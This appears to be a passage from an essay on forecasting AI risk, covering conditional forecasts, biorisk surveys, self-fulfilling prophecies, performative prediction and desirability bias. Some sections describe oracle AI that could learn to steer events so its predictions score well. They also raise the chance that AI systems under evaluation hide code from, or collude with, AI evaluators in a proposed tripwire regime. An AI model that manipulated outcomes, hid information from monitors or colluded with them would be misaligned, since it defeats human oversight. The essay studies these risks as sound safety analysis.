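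Dynomight and Hanson both accept that prices mislead when the decision rests on information that traders didn't have, and they disagree mainly about how easily this can be prevented. A company board that will vote tomorrow can probably follow Hanson's advice, but a forecaster who asks today what will happen if parliament regulates in 2029 can't. Parliament will have learned a great deal about AI by then, so Hanson's problematic sequence is part of the question. Dynomight's warning therefore applies to most long-range forecasts of AI policy, even if Hanson is right about well-run decision markets.

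Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* proposes a less demanding form of randomisation, in which an organisation randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted. In the regulation example, 72% of the futures in which parliament wants to regulate are dangerous cases, whether the law is adopted or randomly rejected. The accident risk is 29.9% when the law is rejected and 15.0% when it is adopted, so the comparison correctly shows that the law halves the risk.

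In this example, the market would have to condition on the rejection being random. If the forecaster groups random rejections with all the futures in which parliament never wanted the law, the risk without regulation rises only from 9.8% to 10.1%, and the law still looks harmful. Hanson's version works without the extra condition only when adoption is otherwise almost certain.

### Conditional trees

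A conditional forecast can be useful even when it gives no information about effects. In 2024, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues published *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which tests ways to improve forecasts. They asked experts to build simplified networks of questions in which the answer to an earlier question would shift the forecast of a distant outcome. They wanted to learn which near-term events are worth watching.

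According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of public questions based on the study, the work ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters. The "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The series makes a conditional pair from this question and each of the four nearer-term questions that the study found most informative. The participants made their forecasts before most of today's AI systems existed, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its estimates.

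One sensible indicator was whether somebody would shut down an AI system because it had shown power-seeking behaviour. If the risk of disaster were higher in the cases with a shutdown, that wouldn't mean people should leave such systems running, since the shutdown would also be evidence that dangerous systems exist. Similarly, "Will parliament regulate?" would be a reasonable indicator in the regulation example, because learning the answer changes the estimated accident risk from 11.1% to either 15.0% or 9.8%. But a planner who treated the tree as a list of things to do or prevent would try to prevent the law when they should support it.

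### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) comes closer to what a planner needs. The study asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then repeated the estimate for thirteen possible AI capabilities and for several combinations of safeguards. The experts' medians were as follows:

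| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza capability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are AI companies' measures to stop users from tricking a model into giving forbidden help, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders. The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, not with the 1.5%, which comes from a different scenario. Influenza synthesis adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of those points.

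This pair of questions applies the most important remedy because it holds the dangerous capability fixed while the safeguards change. The forecasts could still mislead if respondents imagined that governments would adopt the safeguards only after an attack, or only in an otherwise well-governed world. Specifying the reason for adoption would have made the 0.85-point fall a better estimate of the safeguards' effect. The figures are also group medians, so perhaps no individual expert expected a fall of exactly that size.

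The step from 0.3% to 1.5% is harder to interpret. Passing a virology test is evidence of what AI systems can do, not a cause of epidemics. Most participants didn't expect a pass until after 2030, so a respondent who imagined one in early 2026 may have imagined systems that were much more capable in every other way too. FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists by April 2025.

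Taken literally, the forecasts implied the risk should now be 1.5%. But after o3 had passed, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. Their survey used a different panel and a slightly broader definition of the outbreak, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 1.5% applied to an imagined world in which a pass meant more than it did in reality.

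### Are such probabilities good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster can justify a probability with data on similar past events or with a trustworthy theory, but they think neither exists here, which leaves only personal judgement. Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament spent months trying to persuade one another, but their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 still differed. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the forecasting specialists' median was 0.38%.

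Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records don't show which forecaster is right. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is identical but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and around a trillion with a score based on squared errors.

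Those enormous numbers depend on the even spread, which makes very rare events a tiny part of the record. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, their forecasts already look suspect, because that result would occur only about 5% of the time if the 1% were right. Forecasters can collect some evidence this way about how well they handle small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that skill with other rare events may not extend to AI, and that part of their objection is still valid.

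This also applies to the biological forecasts. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the initial answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably when respondents answered again after seeing new experimental results and each other's forecasts. They may have learned something, or they may only have moved towards the group, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a particular danger where there is little evidence.

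A planner can sometimes decide without knowing the probability accurately. In the regulation example, suppose estimates of the chance of dangerous progress range from 5% to 60% instead of a firm 30%. If regulation halves the risk, it lowers it by 2.9 to 12.8 percentage points, which is worth $2.9 billion to $12.8 billion. A law that costs $2 billion is worth it anywhere in that range. A law that costs $6 billion is worth it only if the chance of dangerous progress is above about 22%, so experts would only have to settle whether the chance is above that level. This fits the essay's advice to prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The weak point is the assumption that the law halves the risk, and the planner should spend most of the research money on checking it.

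Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is a claim about a policy's effect, and a commenter on their essay reasonably objected that uncertainty should count against it too. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone can hold that view whatever the probabilities are, so it belongs in the preference layer, as a statement of how much evidence a government should need before it restricts anyone.

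Another commenter asked what "no mitigation" could mean for AI. The risk from an asteroid if nobody acts is clear enough, but a world with today's AI and no safety work is hard to imagine, because companies make their systems more reliable and controllable as a normal part of improving a product. This is a good reason to compare one named law with the present rules, rather than "action" with "inaction".

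The essay accepts forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, since such events are less unusual and forecasters can build a track record predicting them. A layered forecast contains many such questions, including how many companies will comply with a law and how often a test finds a fault. The objection is strongest against the final step, which infers the probability of a catastrophe from those answers.

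### Conditions that never occur

If a forecaster estimates the accident risk under five alternative laws, at most one of those laws will take effect, so no one can check at least four of the estimates against what happens. The remaining estimate may be unrepresentative, because parliament chose that law for a reason. Critics can fairly ask why forecasters should take care over estimates that no one will check.

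*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, which rewards top forecasters for accurately predicting one another's judgements. This gives them a reason to make an effort when the real outcome is unavailable. It can't correct a mistake they all share, and it may encourage them to stay close to any median that has already been published.

Randomised experiments offer a better check, because they make both conditions happen. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It assigned some of them at random to use the internet alone, and the others to use the internet and the LLMs of summer 2025. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters beforehand what share of each group would complete all three of the most important tasks:

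| Group | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. The median forecasts implied that LLMs would add 15 percentage points, so the forecasters misjudged the effect of LLMs as well as the difficulty of the tasks. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, came closest, although the groups were small. The trial tested models that are now more than a year old, so it can't show how much today's models would help.

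Even this good evidence changed the forecasts of catastrophe only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also said in advance how they would react to a new trial with later models. If 25% of the people with LLMs succeeded and only 5% of those without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. A repeat of the trial would test only their answer for the result that occurred, but it would show whether forecasters change their minds by as much as they said they would.

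## When publishing a forecast changes the outcome

A forecaster who has estimated the trend, the likely reactions and the effect of a policy still has to decide what to publish, and publishing a forecast can change the outcome. The American sociologist Robert Merton described two ways this happens. In a 1936 paper on the unintended consequences of action, he gave the example of Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. Socialists who spread the prediction encouraged workers to organise, and the unions slowed the process Marx had predicted. Merton later called such a forecast a "suicidal prophecy".

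Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes the opposite case, using an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its debts. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails within two days. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a false belief that people make true by acting on it. Those who predicted the failure can then cite it as proof that they were right all along, although the bank would have survived for many years without the rumour.

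Bertrand de Jouvenel illustrated the self-defeating case with a puzzle about Troy, quoted in Horx Zukunftsinstitut's *Das zweite prognostische Paradox* (2010). If an event is bound to happen, someone can in principle predict it. Suppose Cassandra had predicted that Troy would fall because its citizens would bring a wooden horse inside the walls. If they had believed her, they would have kept the horse out, and the inevitable event would not have happened. In the myth, the Trojans don't believe Cassandra, so she is right. She could have avoided the contradiction by saying that Troy would fall if the horse came in, and leaving the Trojans to decide whether to let it in.

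### How a public forecast can still be correct

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) traces the scientific debate to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In his 1928 thesis, Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false.

Two papers published in 1954 were more hopeful. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani assumed that a forecaster could predict an outcome correctly in private, and asked whether any public prediction of it would also be correct. They proved that a correct public prediction exists if the quantities have upper and lower limits and if people's reactions are continuous, so that a tiny change in the published number never makes the outcome jump. To find that prediction, the forecaster also has to know how people will react. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting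 Predictions* (Rochberg 1967), a RAND paper, quotes their view that the real world normally meets the proof's conditions. Grunberg and Modigliani also admitted that the proof doesn't help with predicting correctly in private, which they thought was the main difficulty.

Herbert Simon applied the same reasoning to election polls. Some voters move towards the party that leads in the polls, which Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues call the bandwagon effect in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. Others move towards the party that trails (the underdog effect). Suppose that 55% of voters intend to choose a candidate before any poll appears, and that she loses half a point for every point by which the published figure exceeds 50%, because some voters sympathise with the underdog. If a pollster publishes 55%, she wins 52.5%. If the pollster publishes 52.5% instead, she wins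 53.75%. The forecast is correct if the pollster publishes 53.3%, because she then wins 53.3%. With a bandwagon effect of the same strength, the pollster would have to publish 60% to be correct.

In the bandwagon case, each revision to the forecast moves the result again, but the steps keep shrinking and add up to only five points. Publishing 55% moves the result to 57.5%, publishing 57.5% moves it to 58.75%, and so on towards 60%. Rochberg describes a similar regress in which a president predicts a fall in the stock market. Some investors sell because they believe him, others because they expect the believers to sell, and others because they expect those sales too. If only a fraction of the investors at each stage go on to consider the next one, the total effect has a limit.

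A *self-consistent forecast* is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. If g(F) is the probability of the outcome after somebody publishes the forecast F, a self-consistent forecast satisfies

F = g(F)

Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*. A graph can show why one must exist. It has the published probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0% to 100%, so the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve that shows the reaction can't start below the diagonal at the left edge, because no probability is below 0%. It can't end above the diagonal at the right edge, because no probability is above 100%. A curve without jumps therefore has to meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to many numbers at once, so in principle a ministry could publish mutually consistent forecasts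 of employment, investment and accidents.

Votes come in whole numbers, so a candidate's share can only change in small jumps. In a large electorate this hardly matters unless a slight change in a poll moves a whole bloc of voters. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a more serious problem in a model of an economy under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

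### Three reactions to a 30% risk

In the accident example, the risk is 30% without a response and 5% with one, so each percentage point added to the chance of a response lowers the total risk by a quarter of a point. Now suppose the chance of a response depends entirely on the risk the forecaster publishes, instead of rising from 60% to 80% with publication, as assumed earlier. The rules below are also invented.

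Under the first rule, the chance of a response is twice the published risk:

risk = 30% − 0.25 × 2F = 30% − 0.5F

If a forecaster publishes a risk of 30%, the chance of a response is 60% and the true risk becomes 15%. If the forecaster then corrects the figure to 15%, the chance of a response falls to 30% and the risk rises to 22.5%. A self-consistent forecast F, which stays correct after it is published, solves F = 30% − 0.5F, which gives 20%. The chance of a response is then 40%, and the risk is 20%, as forecast.

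Under the second rule, governments are more easily alarmed. The chance of a response is six times the published risk, up to a maximum of 100%. There is still a self-consistent forecast, which is 12%, because a 72% chance of a response lowers the risk by 18 points. But a forecaster who keeps publishing the latest corrected figure will never find it:

| Publication | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
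| First | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 15% | 5% |
| Third | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Fourth | 18.8% | 5% |
| Fifth | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| Sixth | 19.7% | 5% |

If the forecaster publishes once a year, the government sets up a safety programme after one report, closes it after the next and restarts it a year later. Each report would be a sensible correction of the last but would still be wrong. Smaller corrections solve the problem in this example. A forecaster who publishes 5%, sees that the risk is now 22.5% and moves only halfway publishes 13.75% next, then about 11.6% and 12.1%, and soon settles at 12%. In practice, nobody can observe a risk so directly or so quickly. Rochberg sketches equations for a similar but slower feedback loop, in which predictions of famine prompt research that raises the food supply only years later.

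Under the third rule, everyone responds if the published risk is 20% or higher, and nobody responds if it is lower. Publishing 20% or more makes the risk 5%, while publishing anything less makes it 30%, so no published number can be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani's proof doesn't apply because the reaction jumps over the diagonal instead of crossing it. A similar jump could occur wherever a law or an emergency plan takes effect at a stated level of risk.

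Perdomo shows that a forecaster can still achieve a kind of accuracy here by choosing the published number at random. Suppose the forecaster publishes 19.99% in 60% of cases and 20% in the other 40%. The average risk is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. Over many forecasts, accidents would happen about as often as predicted, and a reviewer who grouped all the forecasts near 20% would find them well calibrated. But they would be almost useless, because the forecaster gives practically the same number whether the true risk is 30% or 5%. Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts are achievable however people react, but also that they can explain none of the variation in outcomes. For a single accident forecast, the method would also make whether the government acts depend on chance.

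The pair "30% without a response, 5% with one" is correct under all three rules, because people's reactions determine which figure applies but don't change either one. This holds only if publication doesn't affect the technology, for instance by attracting more investment, or how well governments respond. A panicked government might pass a worse law than a calm one, and then the 5% would be too low. The figures also have to be intervention forecasts, as in the regulation example.

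### Retraining a model on its own effects

Computer scientists took up the problem because companies regularly retrain predictive models on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank later retrains its model on data its own decisions helped create.

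Training a model means choosing the version with the lowest *loss*, a measure of error. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that result from using it. Retraining it on those data would produce the same model, so a stable model is the machine-learning counterpart of a self-consistent forecast. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is tested on the data that result from its own use.

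Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. The answer depends on three quantities. The first, ε, measures how strongly the data change when the model changes. The second, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and the third, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Retraining converges if

ε < γ/β

If the model is a single probability and the loss is the squared error, γ/β equals 1. A one-point change in the forecast must then change the outcome by less than one point. Under the first rule for the accident forecast, the outcome changes by half a point, so the updates settle. Under the second, it changes by one and a half points until the response becomes certain, and the updates alternate forever.

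The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes repeated retraining as the foundational method and lists several variations. One uses the results of several earlier rounds of training instead of only the last, much like the forecaster who moved halfway. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to every learning method whose average extra loss per round, compared with the best fixed model in hindsight, is guaranteed to shrink towards zero.

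A stable model can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the worst available model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. In the loan example, suppose a borrower's chance of default is 10% plus 0.8 times the chance that the bank predicts. Retraining leads the bank to predict 50%, and half the borrowers then default. The average squared error is 0.25, which is higher than for any other prediction. Predicting 0% would lead to 10% of borrowers defaulting, and predicting 100% would lead to 90% defaulting. The error would be 0.10 in both cases, so a bank that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one with fewer defaults.

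### When exaggeration earns a better score

Forecasting competitions often pay participants according to a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, where a lower score is better. Under such a rule, forecasters can expect the best score if they report what they believe, provided their reports don't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that when reports do affect the outcome, the best-scoring report is generally no longer honest.

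For example, under the first rule for the accident forecast, a forecaster who publishes the self-consistent 20% can expect a squared error of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Publishing 27.5% instead raises the chance of a response to 55%, which lowers the true risk to 16.25%. The expected squared error is then about 0.149, the lowest that any forecast can achieve. The 27.5% forecast is more than 11 points too high, but it makes an accident less likely and therefore makes the outcome easier to predict.

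A reader commenting on the companion post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, explains that forecasters gain both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable, but that an ordinary scoring rule balances only the first incentive against the penalty for error. The reader suggests that this could also explain human overconfidence. If confidence makes success more likely, a person may do best by being somewhat more confident than the facts justify.

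In the accident example, the exaggeration happens to reduce the danger. If forecasts of an accident made one more likely, the same scoring rule could reward a forecaster for causing it, because a nearly certain disaster is as easy to predict as a nearly impossible one. Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial remedy for questions with two possible outcomes. If the forecaster's influence is limited, a suitable scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring report as close as desired to a self-consistent one. No scoring rule can do this in general when there are more than two outcomes.

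The researchers were partly concerned with oracle AI, meaning systems that answer questions and make predictions. A developer who trained such a system to score well might unintentionally train it to steer events. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson examine training methods that avoid creating an incentive to steer events. With a stop-gradient, training adjusts the prediction as though the outcome were fixed, so the system gets no credit for making the outcome easier to predict. Its predictions would still affect people, and if several predictions were self-consistent, training would not necessarily lead to the one people would prefer.

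### Warnings and regulatory tripwires

Rochberg noticed that people often say "If A isn't done, then B will happen" to get A done, and that they may mean something much weaker. Applied to AI, "if governments don't regulate, there will be a serious accident" could mean any of the following:

- An accident will become possible.
- An accident will become more likely.
- An accident will happen, but governments will almost certainly regulate.
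- An accident will happen, and will probably happen even if governments regulate.

The last two readings have opposite implications for whether to regulate, and a speaker who wants action has little reason to say which one they mean. Giving separate forecasts with and without regulation removes most of the ambiguity. For example, "30% without regulation, 5% with it" supports regulation much more strongly than "30% without regulation, 28% with it", although both fit the second reading. A separate estimate of how likely governments are to regulate would address the third.

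Abaluck's June 2026 proposal would base regulation on a conditional warning. An outside agency would run several AI models as evaluators, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. The evaluators would forecast the probability of specific disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if current and planned development continued. If the probability passed a threshold, companies would have to stop developing more advanced models while people carried out an extensive audit. The pause would end when the forecast probability of disaster, if development resumed, had fallen for a fixed period.

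The phrase "if development continued" is essential. Suppose, as in the third rule, that regulators paused development whenever the unconditional risk of an accident was at least 20%, and that the risk was 30% if development continued and 5% if it paused. An unconditional forecast of 30% would cause a pause and then fall to 5%, development would resume, and the forecast would return to 30%. A forecast that assumes continued development would stay at 30% during the pause. It would fall only if engineers made the systems safer or new evidence showed that the danger was smaller than it seemed. Publishing it doesn't make it false, because a pause only means that its condition isn't met.

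The same feature makes the system hard to check. If regulators pause development at 30%, nobody finds out whether 30% was right. Evaluators who overestimated every risk could keep development paused indefinitely without making a visible mistake. Abaluck would therefore test them on more frequent events, such as release dates, new benchmark results and security incidents short of a disaster, and require them to prove themselves against human forecasters before anyone relied on them. His own analysis suggests that the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public but not as well as superforecasters. As with human forecasters, success on frequent events might not extend to unprecedented ones.

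Companies would react to the evaluators as well as to the regulators. They might take more care so that they stay below the threshold, which Abaluck welcomes. They might instead hide information, and he proposes penalties up to criminal liability and the loss of permission to train advanced models. The AI systems being evaluated might also hide code from the evaluators or collude with them, which he thinks nobody could entirely prevent. A forecast of these reactions is part of the reaction layer, because a tripwire that companies can evade may show a lower risk just when the real risk is rising.

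Abaluck's example of a precise question is whether a biological incident will kill at least a million people if OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. A responsible company would release the model on those terms only if it had good reason to think the model harmless, so the conditional forecast could be low even if removing the safeguards would be very dangerous. Abaluck acknowledges that forecasts of what each policy would change are in principle more relevant to decisions, but he prefers the simpler condition because the effect of a regulation depends on its details. His forecasts are therefore better suited to showing that some action is needed than to choosing which action to take.

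Setting the threshold also requires a value judgement. Abaluck considers immediate action necessary if the risk of human extinction within a year is above 10%, but leaves lower thresholds to a separate analysis.

### Roadmaps and races

Moore's law was a self-fulfilling forecast that did a lot of good. It began as an observation and became a target for chip makers, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues report that the US Semiconductor Industry Association used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate research and long-term planning. Chip makers and the companies that build their production machines need to know each other's schedules for the next generation. If everyone works towards the same date, the chips are more likely to arrive on that date.

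Moore's law differs from Merton's bank rumour because it began as an accurate description of progress. The industry also had to be capable of meeting the target, because a shared belief can coordinate people only within the limits of what they can do. If the roadmap had set a target of making chips a thousand times better every year, companies would have missed the target and stopped using it.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, have similar effects. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring AGI sooner. Pessimistic ones may discourage investment or make governments complacent. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Investors also respond to products and revenue, and forecasters respond to the same evidence. To measure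 the effect of forecasts, researchers would need to find changes in investment that followed a forecast and that no other news could explain.

A race between countries could be a more harmful case. Merton describes two countries that believe war between them is inevitable. Each treats the other's defensive measures as preparations to attack, both build up their weapons, and the expectation of war helps cause one. A forecast that a rival country will rush to build powerful AI could work the same way. Officials who believe it may cut safety testing to stay ahead, and the rival may take this as evidence that it has to hurry too.

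Suppose the chance of such a race is 20% if the published forecast is 40% or lower, and 80% if the forecast is 60% or higher. Between 40% and 60%, each extra point in the forecast adds three points to the true chance. Three forecasts are then self-consistent: 20%, 50% and 80%. The 50% forecast is unstable. If the forecaster publishes 51%, the true chance is 53%, and publishing each corrected figure leads to 59%, 77% and finally 80%. The other two are stable and have the same expected squared error. Neither accuracy nor the score therefore gives the forecaster a reason to choose between them, although a race is four times as likely if the forecaster publishes 80% rather than 20%.

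An 80% forecast of a race would look like good forecasting if a race followed. Merton had this problem in mind when he complained that self-fulfilling prophecies perpetuate "a reign of error". He also gives an example of how to detect them. White union members in the United States excluded Black workers from their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Merton argues that exclusion left many of those workers with little alternative to strikebreaking, because employers facing strikes offered jobs that were otherwise closed to them. When unions in some industries began to admit Black workers, strikebreaking by them virtually disappeared, which showed that the belief had depended on the policy of exclusion.

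Governments can't easily run that test on an AI race, but they can publish the condition behind the forecast. Stating the forecast as "an 80% chance if each side expects the other to rush, and 20% if both expect restraint" draws attention to inspections and other ways for the two sides to check on each other. This may not be enough. Merton doubted that information alone could break a self-fulfilling prophecy, and a government that distrusts its rival may read the 20% as wishful thinking.

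### What to publish

A forecaster who expects people to react to a forecast can publish one forecast that assumes a response and another that assumes none, publish a single forecast that accounts for the reaction to it, or withhold the forecast. Some publish the risk without a response as their headline figure and don't state that assumption. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* offers this as an explanation for why climate scientists often sound gloomier in the media than in their papers. If they allowed for the measures people will take, they might weaken the alarm that leads people to take them.

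The table shows the incentive to exaggerate in the earlier example, where an accident does $100 billion of damage and a response costs $15 billion. It applies the first rule, under which the chance of a response is twice the published risk.

| Published risk | Chance of a response | True risk | Expected damage plus cost of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (self-consistent) | 40% | 20% | $26 billion |
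| 27.5% (best expected score) | 55% | 16.25% | $24.5 billion |
| 30% (risk without a response) | 60% | 15% | $24 billion |
| 50% (exaggeration) | 100% | 5% | $20 billion |

Publishing the only accurate number in the table leads to the worst result. A forecaster who cares about the public might therefore feel justified in publishing 50%, assuming that they have estimated the costs correctly and have the right to decide for everyone else how to weigh them. Publishing 50% also works only while people believe the forecaster. Rochberg warns that inaccurate predictions damage a source's reputation, and that people mostly ignore predictions obviously made to influence them. After a few false alarms, people might respond to a 50% forecast no more than they once did to an honest 20%, and the forecaster would no longer be able to warn them of a real 50% risk.

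The conditional pair can achieve the same result without misleading the government. A government that reads "30% without a response, 5% with one" can see that the response is worth its cost. If it acts on that, the expected total is $20 billion. If it rejects the response because it values the forgone benefits of AI more highly, that is its choice to make. The pair works only if readers use both halves. A newspaper may print only the 30%, so the forecaster should put the condition in the same sentence as the number.

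A self-consistent number is easier to quote, and it suits an insurer, but it doesn't show how much it depends on the reader's response. A minister told only "20%" might consider that risk tolerable and decide not to respond, which would raise it to 30%. The number also depends on a guess about politics. If the true chance of a response is equal to the published risk instead of twice as high, publishing 20% leads to a risk of 25%. If the chance is three times the published risk, the resulting risk is 15%.

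The strongest objection to publishing a self-consistent number is that doing so can become manipulation. To find the number, the forecaster has to ask how people will react to each possible number, as a propagandist would. Requiring self-consistency limits the abuse when only one number qualifies. In the race example three do, so a forecaster who chooses between 20% and 80% is choosing between two futures while appearing only to predict one. Forecasters who publish a self-consistent number should therefore state the reaction they assumed and whether other numbers would also have been self-consistent.

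Withholding a forecast avoids a public reaction, unless someone leaks it. This is reasonable when publication could cause serious harm and readers could do little good with the information. A bank supervisor who thinks a solvent bank has a 10% chance of failing may reasonably keep quiet, because a public warning could start a run. Even a pair of conditional forecasts might start one. "The bank will survive unless depositors panic" is true of many sound banks, but it would alarm the customers of any bank the supervisor named.

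Horx Zukunftsinstitut takes the case for secrecy to its extreme, suggesting that only unpublished forecasts can be valid, and then asks what purpose they would serve. A private forecast can still inform the people who receive it, but the objection is that this gives them an advantage over everyone else. An AI company that kept an alarming forecast from regulators could influence policy as effectively as one that published a false reassurance, and the public would still react to other people's forecasts.

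People can also draw conclusions from the absence of a forecast. Rochberg imagines a basketball coach whose team is expected to lose by eight points. If he predicts a narrow win, his players discount his optimism and believe roughly what they did before. If he says nothing, they may infer that he expects a heavy defeat, and their morale may collapse. Similarly, a government that published an AI risk estimate every year and then suddenly stopped could alarm people more than a high estimate would.

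Most AI forecasts should therefore use the conditional pair by default and give the chance of a response separately, with a date. A forecaster who withholds a forecast should give a sealed copy to someone independent, along with a release date and the reason for the delay. The reason lets others see whether the forecaster acted on a prediction they can later examine, such as "publication could start a panic", or on a preference, such as "we wanted the bill to pass".

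## Recording preferences separately from expectations

A forecaster who withholds a forecast because they want a bill to pass knows that a preference is influencing them. More often, preferences affect forecasts unnoticed. People may judge an outcome more likely because they hope for it or dread it. They may try to persuade an audience with a number they don't believe. They may also announce a target with a date, which other people then repeat as a prediction.

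Each problem needs a different remedy. Feedback can help someone who sincerely overestimates the chance of a good outcome, but not a lobbyist who knowingly misstates it. A company can set a target without estimating its chance of reaching it, so there may be no probability to correct. It can be hard to tell which problem a statement has. Sarma and colleagues point out that much of the evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research comes from researchers at the leading companies, who have an incentive to emphasise its contribution. An employee who says that AI will soon do half of their work may be hoping, advertising or repeating the company's plan.

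### How much hope changes a probability

*Desirability bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one doesn't. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, looked for it in six Delphi studies, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Participants systematically gave desirable developments higher probabilities than neutral ones, and undesirable developments lower probabilities. The bias shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear.

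Some of that difference may be accurate, since people work towards what they want. Engineers who hope for safer AI systems may also be building them. Evidence from elections is also hard to interpret. Donald Granberg and Edward Brent found that in US presidential elections from 1952 to 1980, voters who expected their preferred candidate to win outnumbered those who expected a defeat by about four to one. Hope may explain only part of this, because voters often have friends who share their politics, which gives them misleading evidence, and some may come to prefer the candidate they expect to win.

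Laboratory experiments can isolate how wanting an outcome affects people's predictions of it. Psychologists show people a pack of cards, tell them how many are marked, and set whether drawing a marked card wins or loses them money. People predict a marked card more often when drawing one wins them money. When they are asked for a probability instead, the effect is much weaker and often absent. This is a good reason to ask for percentages instead of yes-or-no predictions, although hope can probably influence forecasts about AI more, because the odds are unknown.

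People can also misjudge something they have just experienced. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced software developers 19% slower, while the developers believed the tools had made them 20% faster. This is a reason not to treat enthusiastic reports as measurements, although the trial doesn't show that hope caused the mistake, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

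Averaging the panel's estimates does little to remove the effect of preferences if most members want the same thing. Suppose that wanting an outcome adds eight percentage points to a person's estimate and not wanting it subtracts eight. In a panel of 20 with ten people on each side, the errors cancel. If 18 people want the outcome and two don't, the average is 6.4 points too high. Ecken and colleagues warn that decisions may suffer when experts share a strong preference, and propose estimating after the last round how far the bias has affected the results. Measuring the bias in each panel is safer than subtracting a standard number of points, because the members of another panel may want different things, or want them less.

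An organiser can also create a one-sided panel on purpose. In slides on manipulating Delphi studies, the German futurist Karlheinz Steinmüller lists tactics such as inviting only experts whose opinions the organiser already knows and offering incentives that attract only some experts. He also gives experts a mock statement to assess, that Germans will be much healthier in 2030 because a basic income lets them eat well. An expert who expects better health but doubts that a basic income would cause it has no good way to answer.

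### Turoff's Policy Delphi

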